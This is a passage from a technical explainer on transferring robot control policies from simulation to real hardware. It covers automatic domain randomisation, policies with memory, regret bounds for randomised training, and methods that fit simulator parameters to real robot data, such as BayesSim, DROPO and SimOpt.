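Reusing the training runs in step 2 reduces the amount of simulation needed. The method also works when some settings are impossible, as long as they do not take up too much of the distribution. For example, no policy can hold a cart in place on a slope where gravity is stronger than the motor. With a required success rate of 50%, the distribution can extend to such slopes, while a higher rate keeps it mostly within the feasible ones.

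The definition of success determines how much return the policy can give up. Suppose the floor robot trains with the full slip penalty on grips between $1 - w$ and $1 + w$, and always finds the speed that is best on average, $1 - w$. If success means earning at least 0.8 per second, the robot succeeds on every floor until $w$ reaches 0.2 and on none beyond it, so the range settles at 0.8 to 1.2 and the shortfall on the real floor is 0.2. If success means earning at least 0.5, the range settles at 0.5 to 1.5 and the shortfall is 0.5. Tiboni and colleagues saw the same effect with a simulated hopper. With the success threshold set to a return of 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800, the method let the median return fall as far as each threshold allowed to gain more variety.

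They then trained policies to push a box with a real robot arm. The box's centre of mass was unknown, and training varied 17 parameters. The table gives the results of 30 real pushes per method, along with the success rate in simulation across the full ranges.

| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Average real distance from target (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% | 8.1 |
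| Full ranges from the start | 0% | 0% | 23.3 |
| Distribution fitted to the full ranges (LSDR) | 38% | 47% | 7.4 |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% | 4.2 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 |

All ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start failed to learn any meaningful behaviour. DORAEMON did much better by widening gradually towards the same ranges, so the failure came mostly from how the policies were trained, not from the objective. Starting with easy variations gives the learning algorithm early successes to build on. A lack of early successes may also explain some reports that wide randomisation "does not work", and a team can check for this by starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually.

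The difference between 60% and 47% is four pushes out of 30, which is too few to rank those two methods with confidence. The differences between these methods and either no randomisation or full ranges are much clearer. DORAEMON's policies also used a history of past observations, and in one real run the arm adjusted to the box's off-centre weight after only a light touch. A policy without memory may therefore not tolerate such wide ranges.

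### Ranges written by a language model

*DrEureka* (2024) uses a large language model to choose randomisation ranges in three stages. First, the language model writes candidate reward functions in code from a description of the task and a summary of the simulator. The system trains a policy with each one and returns the scores to the language model, which writes improved versions. Second, the system runs the best policy in simulation to build a prior distribution over the parameters it could randomise. Third, the language model uses this prior to write the final ranges.

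The middle stage bases the ranges on how an actual policy behaves, much as a sensitivity test does. Unlike DORAEMON and active domain randomisation, the language model can add general knowledge about which physical values are plausible, but it has no measurements of the particular robot.

All of these automatic methods can find the settings that a policy struggles with, or the widest ranges that it can handle, but they cannot determine from simulation alone how far the real robot is from the nominal model. DORAEMON would choose the same range for the floor robot whether the engineer had measured the grip to within 1% or not at all. A method that widens ranges as far as the policy can still succeed can therefore produce a conservative policy for a robot that is already well understood. Limiting the ranges to the plausible error in the nominal model prevents this, and data from the robot can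 reduce that error.

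## Letting the policy work out its surroundings as it acts

A robot also produces data as it works. How a joint responds to a command, or how far a foot slides, depends on mass, friction and motor strength, so a policy that keeps track of recent observations and actions can infer something about the system it is running on. It can work out roughly which of its training simulators it is in and act accordingly, so it does not need one behaviour that suits them all.

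### The floor robot with a memory

Suppose the floor robot's wheels creep slightly even at safe speeds, by an amount that depends on the grip, and a sensor measures this creep. Five seconds of readings at speed 0.5 are enough to work out $g$. In a 100-second run, the robot drives at 0.5 for five seconds and at speed $g$ for the other 95. On the real floor, where $g = 1.0$, it earns $2.5 + 95 = 97.5$ of a possible 100. The best fixed speed for the same training range earns 50.

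Both policies have a transfer drop of zero, since each earns on the real floor what it earned on average in simulation. Their shortfalls are 50 without memory and 2.5 with it. The robot with memory loses points gathering information only once, so on any floor in the range it loses at most 5 points compared with the best speed, whether the run lasts a hundred seconds or ten thousand.

Some tasks can't be solved by a policy without memory. For example, the motor in the one-state system with $a = 1.05$ might be wired backwards, so that $b$ is either 1 or −1. A fixed gain $k$ stabilises the system with $b = 1$ only if it lies between −2.05 and −0.05. With $b = -1$, it must lie between 0.05 and 2.05, so no fixed gain works in both cases. A controller with memory can compare its last few commands with the movements that followed to determine which way the motor is wired.

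### Randomisation as a latent Markov decision process

Chen and colleagues build their theory on this ability to infer the system. They describe domain randomisation as a latent Markov decision process (MDP), which is a set of MDPs that share their states and actions, together with a probability distribution over the set. Each episode uses one MDP drawn from the set, and the agent can learn which one only from what happens when it acts.

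The current state does not show which simulator was drawn, but past transitions provide evidence about it, so the best policy generally depends on the history. The policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average return among all policies with memory. The theory concerns how large its shortfall can be on a real system that belongs to the set.

The shortfall depends on the horizon $H$ and the diameter $D$. A diameter of $D$ means that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second within $D$ steps on average. Each step earns at most 1, so the shortfall is at most $H$. The table gives upper bounds on the shortfall, without constant factors.

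| Set of simulators | Upper bound on the shortfall | Growth with $H$, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ simulators, clearly separated | $D M^3 \log(MH)\log^2(S/\delta^2)/\delta^4$ | None |
| $M$ simulators, any differences | $D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Infinitely many, smooth near the real system | $D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H\mathcal{N})}\,/\,\nu_\epsilon + L\epsilon$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |

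"Clearly separated" means that every pair of simulators has some state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by at least $\delta$ in total. $S$ is the number of states. The logarithms in this bound are smaller than in the original theorem because *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) gives a tighter calculation.

If two simulators are almost identical, the policy may never tell them apart. Confusing them reduces the reward only slightly at each step, but the losses can add up over a long run. This is why the bound without separation grows with $\sqrt{H}$. The average loss per step still shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

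With continuous parameters such as friction, the chance of drawing the real system exactly is zero. The bound for infinite sets therefore uses $\nu_\epsilon$, the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. The constant $L$ limits how fast the policy's return changes with that distance, while $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complex the set is. A small $\nu_\epsilon$ makes the bound very weak. If training varies ten independent parameters, and each has a 10% chance of landing close enough to its real value, then $\nu_\epsilon$ is one in ten billion. In this respect the theory supports randomising few parameters over narrow ranges, as long as those ranges still include the real system.

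Chen and colleagues also proved that for any policy with memory, there is some set of $M$ simulators, with the real system among them, on which its shortfall is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. So no training method can guarantee that the shortfall grows more slowly than $\sqrt{H}$ without an extra condition such as separation. The $\sqrt{DMH}$ lower bound is smaller than the corresponding upper bound by a factor of about $M\sqrt{D}$, so it is still unclear how much a larger set of simulators increases the shortfall.

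### From one good policy to the randomised policy

It is hard to know what $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ actually does, since its only known property is that it has the highest average return. The proof gets around this by constructing a simpler policy $\pi_0$. Suppose $\pi_0$ has a regret of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ simulators. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the lowest average regret, its average is at most $C$ too, and the real system's share of that average is no larger than the whole:

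$$\frac{1}{M}\,\text{Shortfall}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{DR}}, \xi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{Regret}(\pi_0, \xi_i) \;\le\; C.$$

Multiplying by $M$ gives a shortfall of at most $MC$. For example, there might be eleven floors, with grips from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. The robot that measures the grip for five seconds loses at most 5 points on any of them, so the randomised policy loses at most 55 on the real floor. This guarantee is weak for a run of 100 seconds, but over 10,000 seconds 55 points is 0.55% of the best return.

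What remains is to find a good $\pi_0$. For separated simulators, it works by elimination:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidates, and find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. Travel to that state and try that action, repeating this until there is enough evidence.
3. Discard the candidate that explains the results less well.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left, then follow its optimal policy.

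This takes at most $M - 1$ comparisons. The robot does not yet know which candidate's route leads to the chosen state, so it may have to try all $M$ routes. Identification time therefore grows with $M^2$, and the step from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ adds the third factor of $M$.

Without separation, elimination may never finish. In that case, $\pi_0$ acts optimistically. It follows the best policy for the candidate with the highest achievable reward, as if that candidate were the real system, and drops the candidate once the outcomes differ too much from its predictions. Following a wrong candidate's best policy loses little reward as long as that candidate keeps predicting well.

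### How far the theory reaches

The bounds are too loose to predict how a particular robot will perform. With 100 simulators and a diameter of 1, and ignoring constants, the bound without separation stays above $H$, the largest possible shortfall, for about the first 21 million steps. A robot that acts 100 times per second would take about 60 hours to complete them. With a diameter of 10, the bound stays above $H$ for 2.6 billion steps. Separation does not help at these lengths, because with 1,000 states and $\delta = 0.5$ the bound for separated simulators becomes informative only after about 30 billion steps.

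How the shortfall grows is more useful, but it depends on assumptions. If the real system lies outside the family of simulators, the bounds no longer apply, and a policy can at best identify the closest simulator.

Finding the optimal policy, as the theory assumes training does, is also harder when the policy has memory. The reward for learning to learn comes later in the episode, so a training method that puts little weight on later rewards does little to encourage it. *DeXtreme* (2022), a project on turning a cube in a robot hand, could train recurrent policies only after raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.998. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value at 0.99 and 82% at 0.998.

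A finite diameter means that the robot can recover from any mistake. Chen and colleagues proved that without this condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$ even for the best policy with memory. To see why, suppose the floor robot has no creep sensor and learns about the grip only by slipping. If a slip does no harm beyond the penalty of 1, the robot can drive 0.1 faster each second until it slips, then slow down by 0.1. On the real floor it slips once, at 1.1, and earns 96.5 in 100 seconds.

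Now suppose that a slip also ends the run. Only a slip gives the robot new information, and the robot can't use it once the run is over, so memory doesn't help. Its best policy is a fixed speed of about 0.745, which earns 74.5 on the real floor and ends the run early on about a quarter of the training floors.

### A recurrent policy for a robot hand

A robot hand is a good test of memory because the friction and shape of the contacts matter a lot and are hard to measure. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered Shadow hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They varied the block's size by 5%, friction by 30% and masses by 50%, along with damping, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. The policy was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the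 next. Reaching the same performance took about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomisation and about 3 years without any.

The team ran each policy ten times on the real hand and counted successful rotations until the block fell, time ran out or the count reached 50. The LSTM policy had a median of 13. Two versions without memory in the policy had medians of 3.5 and 3, and often got stuck.

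Those three policies ran on the hand at different times, which weakens the comparison. When OpenAI ran the same LSTM policy again a year later, on modified hardware, its average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. Changes to the hand can therefore affect performance as much as memory appeared to. The simulated results are better evidence. With full randomisation, the LSTM again did better than the policies without memory. With no randomisation, both kinds reached the same performance in the same training time, so the LSTM's advantage came from coping with the varied simulators rather than from being a more capable network.

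The LSTM's internal state also contained information about the block. After five seconds of simulated handling, the team could predict from this state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), used much wider randomisation ranges. The team reasoned that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every simulator if the simulators vary enough, so it would have to learn a general way of adjusting to whichever one it was in. They called this emergent meta-learning.

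Choosing such wide ranges by hand is difficult, so they developed automatic domain randomisation:

1. Start with every parameter fixed at its calibrated value.
2. In some episodes, set one parameter to the edge of its current range and draw the others as usual. Record how many goals the policy reaches.
3. Once there are enough results for that edge, take their average. If it is above an upper threshold, move the edge outwards by a small step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.
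4. In the other episodes, draw all parameters from the current ranges and train the policy.
5. Repeat until training ends.

The team tested the method on the block task. The table lists policies from three stages of one training run, two from longer and larger runs, and one with ranges set by hand. Width is the average logarithm of the ranges, so an increase of 0.1 means the ranges are about 10% wider. The simulated tests used the hand-set ranges for all policies.

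| Training ranges | Width | Simulated rotations (mean) | Real rotations (mean) | Real rotations (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longer run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

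A perfect policy would score 50 rotations, so this task gives an unusually direct measure of the shortfall, which falls from about 47 rotations with hand-set ranges to 18 after the longest run. The fairest comparison is between the "large" policy and the one with hand-set ranges, because they had the same network, settings and training time. They scored similarly in simulation, but the "large" policy achieved five times as many rotations on the real hand. The longest run also used more computing power, so its lead is not due to wider ranges alone.

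Wider ranges made the racing drones slower, but here they improved the real-world result. Memory may explain part of this difference, because a policy that can adjust does not have to be cautious about every possible hand at once. The measure also explains part of it. It counts rotations regardless of how long they take within the time limit, so it would not show the kind of slowness that lowered the drones' reward.

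An ordinary solving program worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, and the hand carried them out. A full scramble took 43 successful moves to solve. The best policy, which trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, averaged 26.8 moves over ten trials and finished the full sequence in two of them. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8. The best policy used a cube with built-in sensors to track its faces. With cameras alone, the average was 12.8 moves and no trial reached 43.

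The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The policy still completed several moves under each of these conditions, none of which occurred in training. The team did not measure how much worse the policy performed.

### Testing whether the policy uses its memory

A policy might do well on a real hand without adjusting to it, because its behaviour suits many hands. Akkaya and colleagues tested whether their policy adjusted by running 10,000 simulated trials, in each of which it had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4. The averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in difficult simulators would drop out early, and the average time could fall even if the policy never adjusted.

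In further trials, the team interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- They erased the internal state. The next flips took longer, then the times recovered. The policy rarely dropped the cube.
- They kept the internal state but drew new simulator parameters. Flips slowed down again, and this time failures also became more common.
- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped, then became gradually rarer, but the policy never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been broken from the start.

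Erasing the memory slowed the policy while the hand and cube stayed the same, so the policy must have been using what it had stored. But the delay was much smaller than for the first flip, because the cube was already in a good position. Much of the 1.6-second improvement therefore probably comes from a better grip and not from inference. The higher failure rate after a change of parameters also shows that when the system suddenly changes, a policy that has adjusted to the old system can do worse than one with no stored information.

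Small networks trained to read the internal state predicted whether the cube was larger than average with more than 80% accuracy, but for the cube's mass their accuracy was only 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The policy for the plain block stored more about mass, which matters more there because that policy tosses the block around. Neither policy was trained to estimate these quantities, and each seems to have kept mainly the information its own movements required.

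### Learning from a teacher that knows the parameters

OpenAI's policies had to learn the task and learn to identify the system at the same time, from rewards alone. Teacher-student training separates the two:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning in randomised simulators, with the true parameters as an extra input.
2. Run a student that receives only what the robot's own sensors can provide, including their recent history.
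3. At each step, compare the student's action with what the teacher would have done, and train the student to match it.
4. Install only the student on the robot.

In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a teacher policy that was given the exact shape of the terrain, and a student policy that used only the history of the robot's joint and body measurements. According to He and Xu, the student policy controlled the real ANYmal robot as it walked over varied terrain, without any real-world training.

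The student cannot learn from the teacher how to find out the parameters, because the teacher already knows them. On the floor task, a teacher drives at speed $g$ from the start. In the first second the student has no evidence about $g$, so if it minimises its squared error, it copies the average teacher, drives at 1.0 and slips on half of the training floors. The best policy with memory would start at 0.5 and wait for the sensor readings. Imitation is safer for walking, because ordinary steps reveal a lot about the ground without special tests.

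### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used the same idea but made the student estimate the conditions instead of copying the actions. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a 12 kg quadruped.

In the first phase, an encoder network compresses 17 numbers, including load, motor strength, friction and ground height, into eight numbers called the extrinsics. The policy receives these along with the robot's state, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together. In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to predict the extrinsics from the last half-second of states and actions. It trains on walks in which the policy uses the module's own estimates, so its training data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause. On the robot, the module updates its estimate ten times per second, while the policy acts 100 times per second.

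The module does not have to recover the physical parameters. Some of them have the same effect on the robot's motion, so no history contains enough information to distinguish them, and the policy does not need to.

The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges than training, and redrew the conditions about once per second.

| Policy | Success rate | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 62.4% | 1.13 |
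| Estimates the physical parameters directly | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| Receives the true extrinsics | 76.2% | 1.35 |

Knowing the true extrinsics raises the success rate by 13.8 percentage points over ordinary randomisation. Using half a second of history instead recovers 11.1 of those points and almost all of the difference in distance walked. This is close to the theoretical ideal, although the policy in the bottom row was itself imperfectly trained, so the shortfall from the true optimum may be larger. Estimating the physical parameters directly gave a lower success rate than ignoring them.

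On the real A1, the robot crossed foam and a mattress in every trial and an oily sheet in 90% of trials. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off and a load of more than 8 kg, it rarely fell but did not move forward, so the policy tolerated the load but achieved almost nothing under it.

The hardware comparison is less complete than the simulated one. The team did not run the ordinary randomised policy on the robot for fear of damaging it, and a policy trained with extrinsics is at a disadvantage without them. Most indoor tests had five trials.

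### Longer histories and adaptation between runs

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can use a history of observations and actions directly. In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues trained one on such histories from randomised simulators to control Digit, a humanoid robot. Digit walked outdoors with no further training, according to He and Xu, and coped with disturbances while the network's weights stayed fixed. Researchers call this in-context adaptation, by analogy with a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. Rapid motor adaptation and OpenAI's LSTM work in much the same way but use other networks.

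A robot that falls within seconds may not have time to adapt during a run, but it can adapt between runs. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Biped Locomotion*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained a walking policy for a small humanoid, the Darwin OP2. The policy's behaviour depends on three adjustable numbers. On the robot, a search algorithm tried different values, measured how far the robot walked with each, and kept the best. The search took 25 trials and less than 15 minutes.

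The tuned policy took larger steps than a policy trained with ordinary randomisation over the same ranges, which Yu and colleagues describe as conservative. It was the only one to reach the edge of the 0.8-metre board, though its results varied more over the five test runs. The ordinary policy did not get the 25 trials, but the team argue that so little data would not have improved it much. This approach suits properties that stay the same from run to run, such as motor strength, but it cannot help with a slippery patch that the robot meets halfway through a walk.

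### When memory does not help

Some histories contain no useful evidence. On the real hand, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on one face for a while. They suspect that several seconds with a nearly motionless cube had erased information about flips from its memory. A robot that cautiously avoids demanding movements may also learn little about what it could do.

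Short tasks leave the policy little time to use what it learns. If a run on the floor lasts 10 seconds instead of 100, the policy loses a quarter of the best return by spending five seconds on measurement. In both OpenAI projects, the policy seemed to drop the object often early in a trial, possibly because it had not yet identified the object. The A1 sometimes failed after a sudden drop on stairs or when obstacles caught several legs at once. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such a robot needs cameras to see obstacles before touching them.

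More history can also make training harder without improving the result. When Kumar and colleagues fed the history into the walking policy without a separate module, the gaits looked unnatural and performance in simulation was poor. The racing drones showed no clear gain from a history either, but their policy did no better even with the true parameters, so memory could hardly have helped. Before building any memory, a team can check for this in simulation by training one policy with the true parameters as input and one without, then comparing their returns. For the A1, the difference was nearly 14 percentage points in success rate, which made half a second of history worth using.

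## Fitting the simulator to data from the real robot

A policy with memory has to work out the robot's properties again in every run. If those properties stay the same, an engineer can measure them once and correct the simulator before training. Sometimes the engineer only has to change the values of existing parameters, such as mass or a friction coefficient. If the simulator lacks a physical effect, the engineer has to add a model of it.

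### Estimating parameters from a recording

System identification usually works by replaying what the robot did:

1. Send commands to the robot and record how it moves.
2. Start the simulator in the same state and send it the same commands.
3. Adjust the parameters until the squared difference between recorded and simulated motion is as small as possible.

For the one-state system, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, this takes one line. If the engineer already knows $b$, the best estimate of $a$ is

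$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_t x_t\,(x_{t+1} - b u_t)}{\sum_t x_t^2}.$$

The noise has variance 1, so the typical error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2}$. A controller with a gain of −0.1 keeps the state's variance at about 10 during the recording. The typical error is then about 0.03 after a hundred steps and 0.003 after ten thousand. An error of 0.04 was enough to make the nominal controller fail on this system, so a hundred steps would be too few.

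Even a very long recording can be useless for some parameters. Suppose the engineer knows neither $a$ nor $b$, and records the system while a cautious controller with a gain of −0.3 is running. Every command is then $u_t = -0.3x_t$, and the system follows

$$x_{t+1} = (a - 0.3b)\,x_t + w_t.$$

The recording reveals that $a - 0.3b = 0.75$ and nothing else. All three estimates in the table fit it equally well.

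| Estimate | Best gain for this estimate | Cost on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.75$, $b = 0$ | 0 | infinite |
| $a = 1.05$, $b = 1$ (true values) | −0.11 | 112 |
| $a = 1.35$, $b = 2$ | −0.31 | 212 |

If $b$ were zero, commands would have no effect, so the best controller would send none. On the real system, the state would then grow without limit. Adding random commands during the recording solves the problem, because they vary independently of the state and so reveal the effect of $b$.

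If random commands are too risky, the engineer can randomise over the parameter values that fit the recording. With $b$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 and $a$ set to $0.75 + 0.3b$ each time, the gain with the lowest average cost is about −0.22. This gain is safe, and its cost on the real system is just under 160, compared with 208 for the controller that made the recording. Its cost is still about 40% above the optimum, and only a better recording would remove the difference.

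### Fitting a distribution to recorded data

Least squares returns a single value for each parameter, and an engineer who wants to randomise also needs to know how far that value could be wrong. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, compute a posterior, which is the probability of each parameter value given the recorded data. Their method treats the simulator as a black box:

1. Draw parameters from a wide range, run one fixed policy in each resulting simulator, and summarise each run in a few statistics, such as the average change of state and how it relates to the commands.
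2. Train a network to look at such a summary and predict a probability distribution over the parameters behind it.
3. Run the same policy on the real system and give the network a summary of what happened.
4. Train the final policy on parameters drawn from the distribution that the network returns.

One test was CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole of unknown mass and length. A long, light pole can behave much like a short, heavy one, so the posterior can have several separate peaks. With one version of the method, the posterior density at the true mass was typically about 2.6, compared with 0.53 for the uniform prior. At the true length it was 0.54, so the data had added almost no information about length.

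In two other tasks, a simulated Fetch robot moved a puck over a table with unknown friction. In both, the posterior density at the true friction was about ten times that of the uniform range, but training on the posterior helped much more in the sliding task than in the pushing task. When pushing, the arm could reach the whole table and correct its mistakes, and ordinary randomisation over the full range worked remarkably well. In the sliding task, the robot usually had only one shot, and the right shot depended on the friction. The policy trained on the full range performed very poorly there, while the policy trained on the posterior earned higher rewards when the friction was close to its true value.

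Measuring friction therefore helped most where the policy could not correct itself. However, the "real" system in these tests was the same simulator with hidden parameter values, so the tests did not cover physics that the simulator leaves out.

BayesSim needs to run the policy that produced the real data in simulation too, which rules out recordings of a person moving the arm by hand. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, avoid this by scoring one short stretch of motion at a time. They fit a mean and a variance for each parameter as follows:

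1. Take a recorded state and the actions that followed it.
2. Draw several sets of parameters from the current distribution, put each simulator into the recorded state, and apply the recorded actions.
3. Calculate the mean $\bar s$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the simulated next states, and add a small constant $\epsilon$ to each variance to allow for sensor noise.
4. Score the next state $s'$ that the robot actually reached by its log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is
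$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\det\Sigma + (s' - \bar s)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s' - \bar s)\right].$$
5. Add up the scores over the whole recording, change the means and variances to raise the total, and repeat.

The first term penalises a distribution wider than necessary, and the second penalises one too narrow to explain the data. A plain squared-error fit lacks this balance, and the distribution tends to shrink to a single value.

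The constant $\epsilon$ largely determines how wide the randomisation is. Suppose a pushed box stops at points scattered around the simulator's prediction with a variance of 4 mm², and each 1% change in friction moves the stopping point by 1 mm. The likelihood is highest when $\epsilon$ plus the variance due to friction equals 4. The fit therefore gives friction a standard deviation of 2% when $\epsilon = 0$ and 1% when $\epsilon = 3$. When $\epsilon$ is 4 or more, the fit attributes all the scatter to sensor noise and returns a single friction value. Tiboni and colleagues recommend raising $\epsilon$ until the error between real and simulated motion no longer falls noticeably.

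A posterior is wide when the engineer has little data, whereas DROPO's distribution is wide when the recorded motion varies in ways that no single simulator reproduces. After one recorded push, a single friction value may explain the data perfectly, so DROPO's distribution can be very narrow even though the engineer knows little about the friction. Setting a minimum width would be sensible when the recordings are short.

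DROPO needs the robot only for the recording, which can come from a different task but must include motion that depends on the parameters being estimated. For example, no method can infer the friction of an object that never moves. The engineer also has to synchronise sensors with different delays. A demonstration by hand contains no commands, so the engineer has to infer them from the motion. Tiboni and colleagues tested DROPO on two tasks with real robots and report better transfer than with earlier methods.

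### Updating the simulator between real runs

A fixed recording may not cover the states that the new policy will visit. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, collect fresh data with each new policy instead. Their method, SimOpt, alternates between training and measurement:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of simulator parameters.
2. Run it on the robot three times and record what the sensors observe.
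3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters, and measure how far each run departs from the recordings.
4. Move the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest match.
5. Repeat until the policy works on the robot.

In symbols, step 4 looks for the new distribution parameters $\phi'$ that solve

$$\min_{\phi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi'}}\left[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\phi'} \,\|\, p_\phi) \le \kappa.$$

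Here $\tau_\xi$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real observations, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The constraint limits each change to the distribution, because the current policy trained only on the old distribution $p_\phi$ and may behave erratically far from it.

The first real task was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a sloping hole. The initial policy missed the hole. After one update the peg came much closer, and after two updates, which took about six real runs, it went in on 18 of 20 trials. The largest changes to the simulator were in the rope's physical properties and in how strongly the arm responded to commands.

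The second task was to open a drawer. At first, one finger pressed so hard on the handle that the gripper began to open. After one update based on three real runs, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 trials. Both tasks improved greatly with very little robot time. But the peg task succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

SimOpt does not need to measure the reward on the real robot or observe the full state. In the peg task, the cameras tracked the peg but not the bending of the rope.

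Chebotar and colleagues also trained policies without such updates in a simulated drawer task, randomising the sideways position of the cabinet. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 cm, but at 10 cm it became conservative and reached the handle without opening the drawer. Starting from a narrow distribution and moving it worked better. SimOpt needed three rounds when the target cabinet was 15 cm from its expected position, and five when it was 22 cm away.

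The data can still fail to separate parameters. In the peg task, the fitted compliance and damping of the arm's joints were correlated, since more damping can make up for too much compliance. Collecting data with the current policy is also risky. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* that the policy depends on a good simulator, which in turn depends on informative runs. A policy that barely moves the robot can lead to a poor update of the simulator and then to another poor policy.

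### When more data lead to the right simulator

Fickinger and colleagues study the likelihood approach behind DROPO, which they call offline domain randomisation. Let the dataset contain $N$ transitions, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s'_i$. The training distribution $p_\phi$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the estimator is

$$\hat\phi_N = \arg\max_{\phi = (\mu, \Sigma)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right].$$

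For each recorded transition, the formula averages the transition's probability over simulators drawn from the distribution. The best distribution is the one that makes the whole dataset most probable.

Fickinger and colleagues prove two consistency theorems. In the first, $\hat\phi_N$ converges in probability to $(\xi^*, 0)$, where $\xi^*$ denotes the real system's parameters, so large errors become ever less likely as $N$ grows. The second adds a smoothness assumption and gives almost sure convergence, which means that with probability one the estimate eventually comes within any chosen distance of the truth and stays there.

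In both theorems, the variance of the distribution goes to zero. With unlimited data from one unchanging robot, the policy is therefore trained without randomisation on an exact copy of the real system, and the optimal policy for that copy has no shortfall.

The theorems depend on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The real system is one of the simulators | The real motor's torque levels off, but the simulated motor's does not | The fit approaches the best available approximation |
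| The data identify the parameters | The only recording comes from the controller with gain −0.3 | The fit may approach any of the values that explain the data |
| Every recorded transition has a probability density above some fixed minimum | A simulator without noise cannot reproduce a noisy sensor reading | The log-likelihood can become minus infinity |
| The parameters lie within fixed bounds, and the simulator's predictions change continuously with them | The true friction lies outside the bounds | The fit cannot reach it |
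| The log-likelihood changes at a limited rate with $\phi$ (second theorem only) | A tiny change in a parameter changes the likelihood abruptly | Only the weaker guarantee remains |

Some of these assumptions are stricter than necessary. Ordinary Gaussian noise violates the minimum density because its tails approach zero, but the first theorem still holds if very improbable transitions are rare enough. That theorem also doesn't require the transitions to be independent, as long as their statistics stay the same over time. The abrupt change in a robot's motion when a foot touches the ground need not violate the smoothness assumption, which concerns changes in the parameters. A small change in friction, for example, usually changes the transition probabilities only slightly.

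A lack of identifiability is harder to fix. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the data do not cover enough situations, the estimate converges to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but they cannot bound the size of this set without further assumptions. In the example with gain −0.3, the set contains both the true system and one in which commands have no effect. A good fit to the recording therefore does not guarantee that training on the fitted simulator is safe.

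When the assumptions do hold, the fitted distribution places more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of the true parameters, given enough data. This would strengthen Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous parameters, which is weak when few draws land near the real system. The consistency theorems do not specify how much data is enough.

If the real system is not among the simulators, a further theorem limits the damage. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the real and fitted probabilities of the next state, measured by total variation distance over all states and actions. Then

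$$\text{Shortfall}(\pi) \le \text{Shortfall}_{\text{fitted}}(\pi) + 2H^2\Delta,$$

where $\text{Shortfall}_{\text{fitted}}$ is the policy's shortfall in the fitted simulator. (The theorem itself has $4H^2$, but its proof gives this tighter result.) Rewards are at most 1 per step, so for an episode of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.0005. One badly modelled collision can make $\Delta$ far larger, even if the policy never causes that collision. The bound also treats the fitted simulator as one that redraws its parameters at every step, whereas randomised training normally keeps them fixed for an episode.

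### Adding missing physics

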